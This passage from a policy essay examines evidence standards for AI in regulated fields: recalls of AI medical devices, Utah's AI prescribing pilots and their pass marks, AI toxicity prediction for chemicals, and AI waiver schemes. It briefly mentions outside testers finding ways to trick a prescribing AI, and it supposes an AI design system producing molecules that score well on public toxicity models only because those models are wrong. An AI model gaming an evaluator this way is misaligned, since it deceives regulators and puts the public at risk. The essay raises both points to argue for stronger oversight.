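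A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link look less certain. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

| Group | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 2.1% |
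| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as those with one. Recall rates differed even more between standalone software and software combined with equipment. A scanner, for example, can be recalled for an electrical fault unrelated to its AI. After adjusting for whether a device included equipment and for other features, the researchers estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, and the ranges around those figures overlapped heavily. Lee and colleagues had adjusted for the maker, the clearance year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included equipment.

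Many failures also don't lead to recalls, because someone has to notice them first. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Doctors usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, so hospitals could have checked the model almost as easily as forecasters check a storm track. But hospitals often don't routinely score every model the way forecasters do.

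Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, even though software ought to be easy to correct once someone finds the fault. They suggest that clearances could lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. This would resemble Japan's expiring approvals for cell therapies.

### When a maker asks for trust based on its record

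In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt makers of certain AI tools from review of new products under some conditions. It argued in part that a maker with a cleared product had shown it could develop such software properly. The FDA refused in April 2026.

The FDA's reasons apply well beyond radiology. One clearance shows that one product met the standard, but the maker may use different methods for the next. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA reviewed every device of one type cleared over several years. It had put every one of their applications on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had an authorised product, which is direct evidence that earlier success did not make further checks unnecessary.

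The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if the software went wrong. The FDA replied that a doctor looking at a mammogram often can't tell a correct warning from a false one without a biopsy. People can supervise an AI tool only if they can find out the right answer.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says that it never wanted to reduce safeguards and that slow American rules are hurting patients. Its complaint about repeated paperwork for small changes is reasonable. The FDA's alternative is a "predetermined change control plan", in which a maker agrees in advance what it may change and how it will test each change, and can then update the product without a new application. This saves time and still requires testing. A similar plan could cover AI models that developers replace every few months.

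Khozin, in *AI in Drug Development*, argues that the more transformative an AI tool's makers claim it is, the more validation it needs. Amodei, by contrast, asks regulators to be less sceptical of products that work unexpectedly well. Khozin is right that novel tools need more validation, because experience with older tools is a weaker guide to how a very different one will perform. But if a novel tool also has a very large effect, its maker may be able to answer the extra questions its novelty raises without a bigger trial.

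### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors check an AI system less as its record grows. Its newest pilot began in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI writes initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

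Utah's scheme puts more patients at risk only as results come in, which is a clear advantage over accelerated approval, after which use of a drug jumps before the confirmatory trial has finished. The drugs are already approved and their side effects are known, so the pilot tests only whether the AI chooses well among them. If it chooses badly, a patient can usually stop using the cream.

Stages based only on the number of patients would prove little, because a company could reach its 500th patient with a poor record. Utah's agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, also sets pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, the AI passes the first stage if doctors agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescriptions go out. It passes the second if they agree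 on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, random samples are reviewed each month.

The first pass mark allows at most four disagreements and the second at most nine. The table shows an AI system's chance of passing each one, depending on how often doctors would agree with it in the long run.

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
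|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 98.5% | 68% | 7% |
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |

This is a well-designed test of agreement. With only 1,250 requests, it would pass nearly all very good systems and stop nearly all mediocre ones. Loosening an evidence standard because a system passed such a test is much better than loosening it because a model's confidence is high.

However, a doctor's agreement with the AI is a surrogate endpoint. It doesn't show that patients' skin cleared or that their depression stayed under control. If doctors and the AI tend to make the same mistake, such as renewing a drug that the patient no longer needs, they will still agree. To find out whether patients do better, the state would have to track their health and compare it with that of similar patients who saw a doctor instead.

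The reviewers may also agree with the AI too easily. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may approve a choice he would not have made himself. The state could test for this by having some doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer, and by checking how often two doctors agree. If two doctors working separately agreed on only 95% of cases, a 99% score for the AI would suggest the reviewers were deferring to it.

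Rare harms are also likely to go unnoticed. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 2,000, there is an almost four in five chance that it will make none with the first 500 patients. And doctors reviewing the records can't catch an error that comes from something the patient never mentioned.

Problems that start later can take weeks to detect. Suppose an update causes the AI to make a serious error in 1% of prescriptions, and a doctor checks 20 each week. In about four weeks out of five, the doctor's sample will contain no bad prescriptions, and the first one will take more than five weeks to turn up on average. A regulator could reduce this risk by sending the AI back to the first stage after any major update.

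Utah's experience so far is mostly with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. About three months after it began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But a doctor or other licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Outside testers had found weaknesses that could let someone trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

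Utah's medical board wants the state's AI prescription pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the AI must pass complex cases to a doctor, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor's review. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) accepts that prescription renewals may seem a modest first step but calls the scheme "a flawed regulatory playbook".

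The pilots' legal basis is also fragile. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so the pilots depend on the FDA not intervening.

### Industrial chemicals

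For decades, American regulators have judged new industrial chemicals partly by prediction. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it starts making a new chemical, but it generally doesn't have to run safety tests first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. When data are missing, the EPA compares the new chemical with tested chemicals of similar structure and uses models to estimate its properties from its structure.

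In the early 1990s American and European officials checked such predictions for more than 100 chemicals against results from the basic set of tests that European law required companies to supply. The predictions did well on some questions, such as whether a chemical would break down in the environment, but worse on others, including some physical properties and the effects of repeated exposure on health.

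Newer models have more data to learn from. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues reported results for models trained on European records of about 10,000 chemicals. Across nine hazards, the models were right 80% to 95% of the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless chemicals. They also found that when laboratories repeated the same animal test, the second result matched the first 78% to 96% of the time. For these hazards, a good model may be about as reliable as the animal test it would replace.

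That is a fair argument for dropping some tests, and it supports Amodei's request that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and replace it with methods that include AI models of toxicity.

But the nine hazards were mostly ones that appear quickly, such as skin irritation and poisoning from a single dose, and did not include cancer or harm to unborn children. Developers have far less data on those effects, and people may be exposed to a chemical for many years before anyone notices the harm. A drug that passes a toxicity model still goes through trials in which doctors monitor the people who take it. Industrial chemicals don't go through such trials, so a wrong prediction may not be caught before the chemical reaches the public.

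PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, show how hard such mistakes are to undo. Companies sold them for decades before regulators restricted the best-known ones, and by then almost every American had some in their blood. Stopping production doesn't remove the PFAS already in water and soil.

AI design adds two difficulties. Models predict best for chemicals similar to those they were trained on, but AI is often used to design chemicals unlike existing ones. Companies can also run the EPA's publicly available models, so a design system could search for molecules that score well on them, including some that score well only because the models are wrong. Regulators could limit this by keeping one model private for the final check.

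A sensible rule would accept predictions more readily for chemicals that break down quickly and stay inside a factory, and require real tests for those that persist or that many people will touch. The EPA's models predict fairly well whether a chemical will break down, so the agency could use them to decide which chemicals need more testing.

### Waivers for AI products in general

Some governments are considering schemes that would let companies with AI products apply for exemptions from many kinds of rules. Utah already has one, which is the legal basis for its prescribing pilots. Under the Utah Code, the state can let a company use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it, and can require reporting and safeguards.

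Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) contains examples of these safeguards. It lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it, and it covers only the service the company described. Every law it doesn't expressly waive still applies. Nolla may not suggest that the state endorses its product or use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm.

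The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal version. Companies could ask for a waiver of rules that hold back an AI product, but would have to describe the risks and how they would control them. A waiver would last two years, and the government could renew it for up to ten years in total. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the White House science office, which could overrule the refusal. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

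Britain's proposal is less definite. In October 2025 the government announced plans for an AI Growth Lab, in which selected companies could test AI products while regulators relaxed particular rules for a limited time. It asked for evidence on how the scheme should work. Ministers said supervisors could stop a test and possibly fine a company that broke its terms. The government also suggested barring the scheme from relaxing some protections, including those for safety and fundamental rights. If it does so, the Growth Lab could do little to lower the evidence standard for a drug.

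All three schemes have a time limit, which American accelerated approvals lack. But time limits work only if someone enforces them, as Translarna's repeated renewals in Europe showed. A waiver that the government can renew for ten years carries the same risk, especially if the company has gained many customers by then.

The largest gap in the American bill is that it doesn't require the kind of study required for conditional drug approval. Incident reports can reveal that a product injures people, but rarely that it doesn't work. A better law would require each company to state the outcome it expects to improve, the comparison it will use and the result that would end the waiver. Legion's pass marks show that a regulator can write such terms for an AI product, although they measure agreement with doctors rather than patients' health.

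These schemes also select products because they use AI, which is a poor guide to the risk of waiving a rule. A hospital that tries an AI scheduling tool for a year can compare waiting times and switch the tool off if they get worse. If lawmakers extended the same waivers to AI-designed products, a new flame retardant could qualify. A two-year waiver would probably end before anyone knew whether the chemical caused cancer, and by then it might be in millions of sofas.
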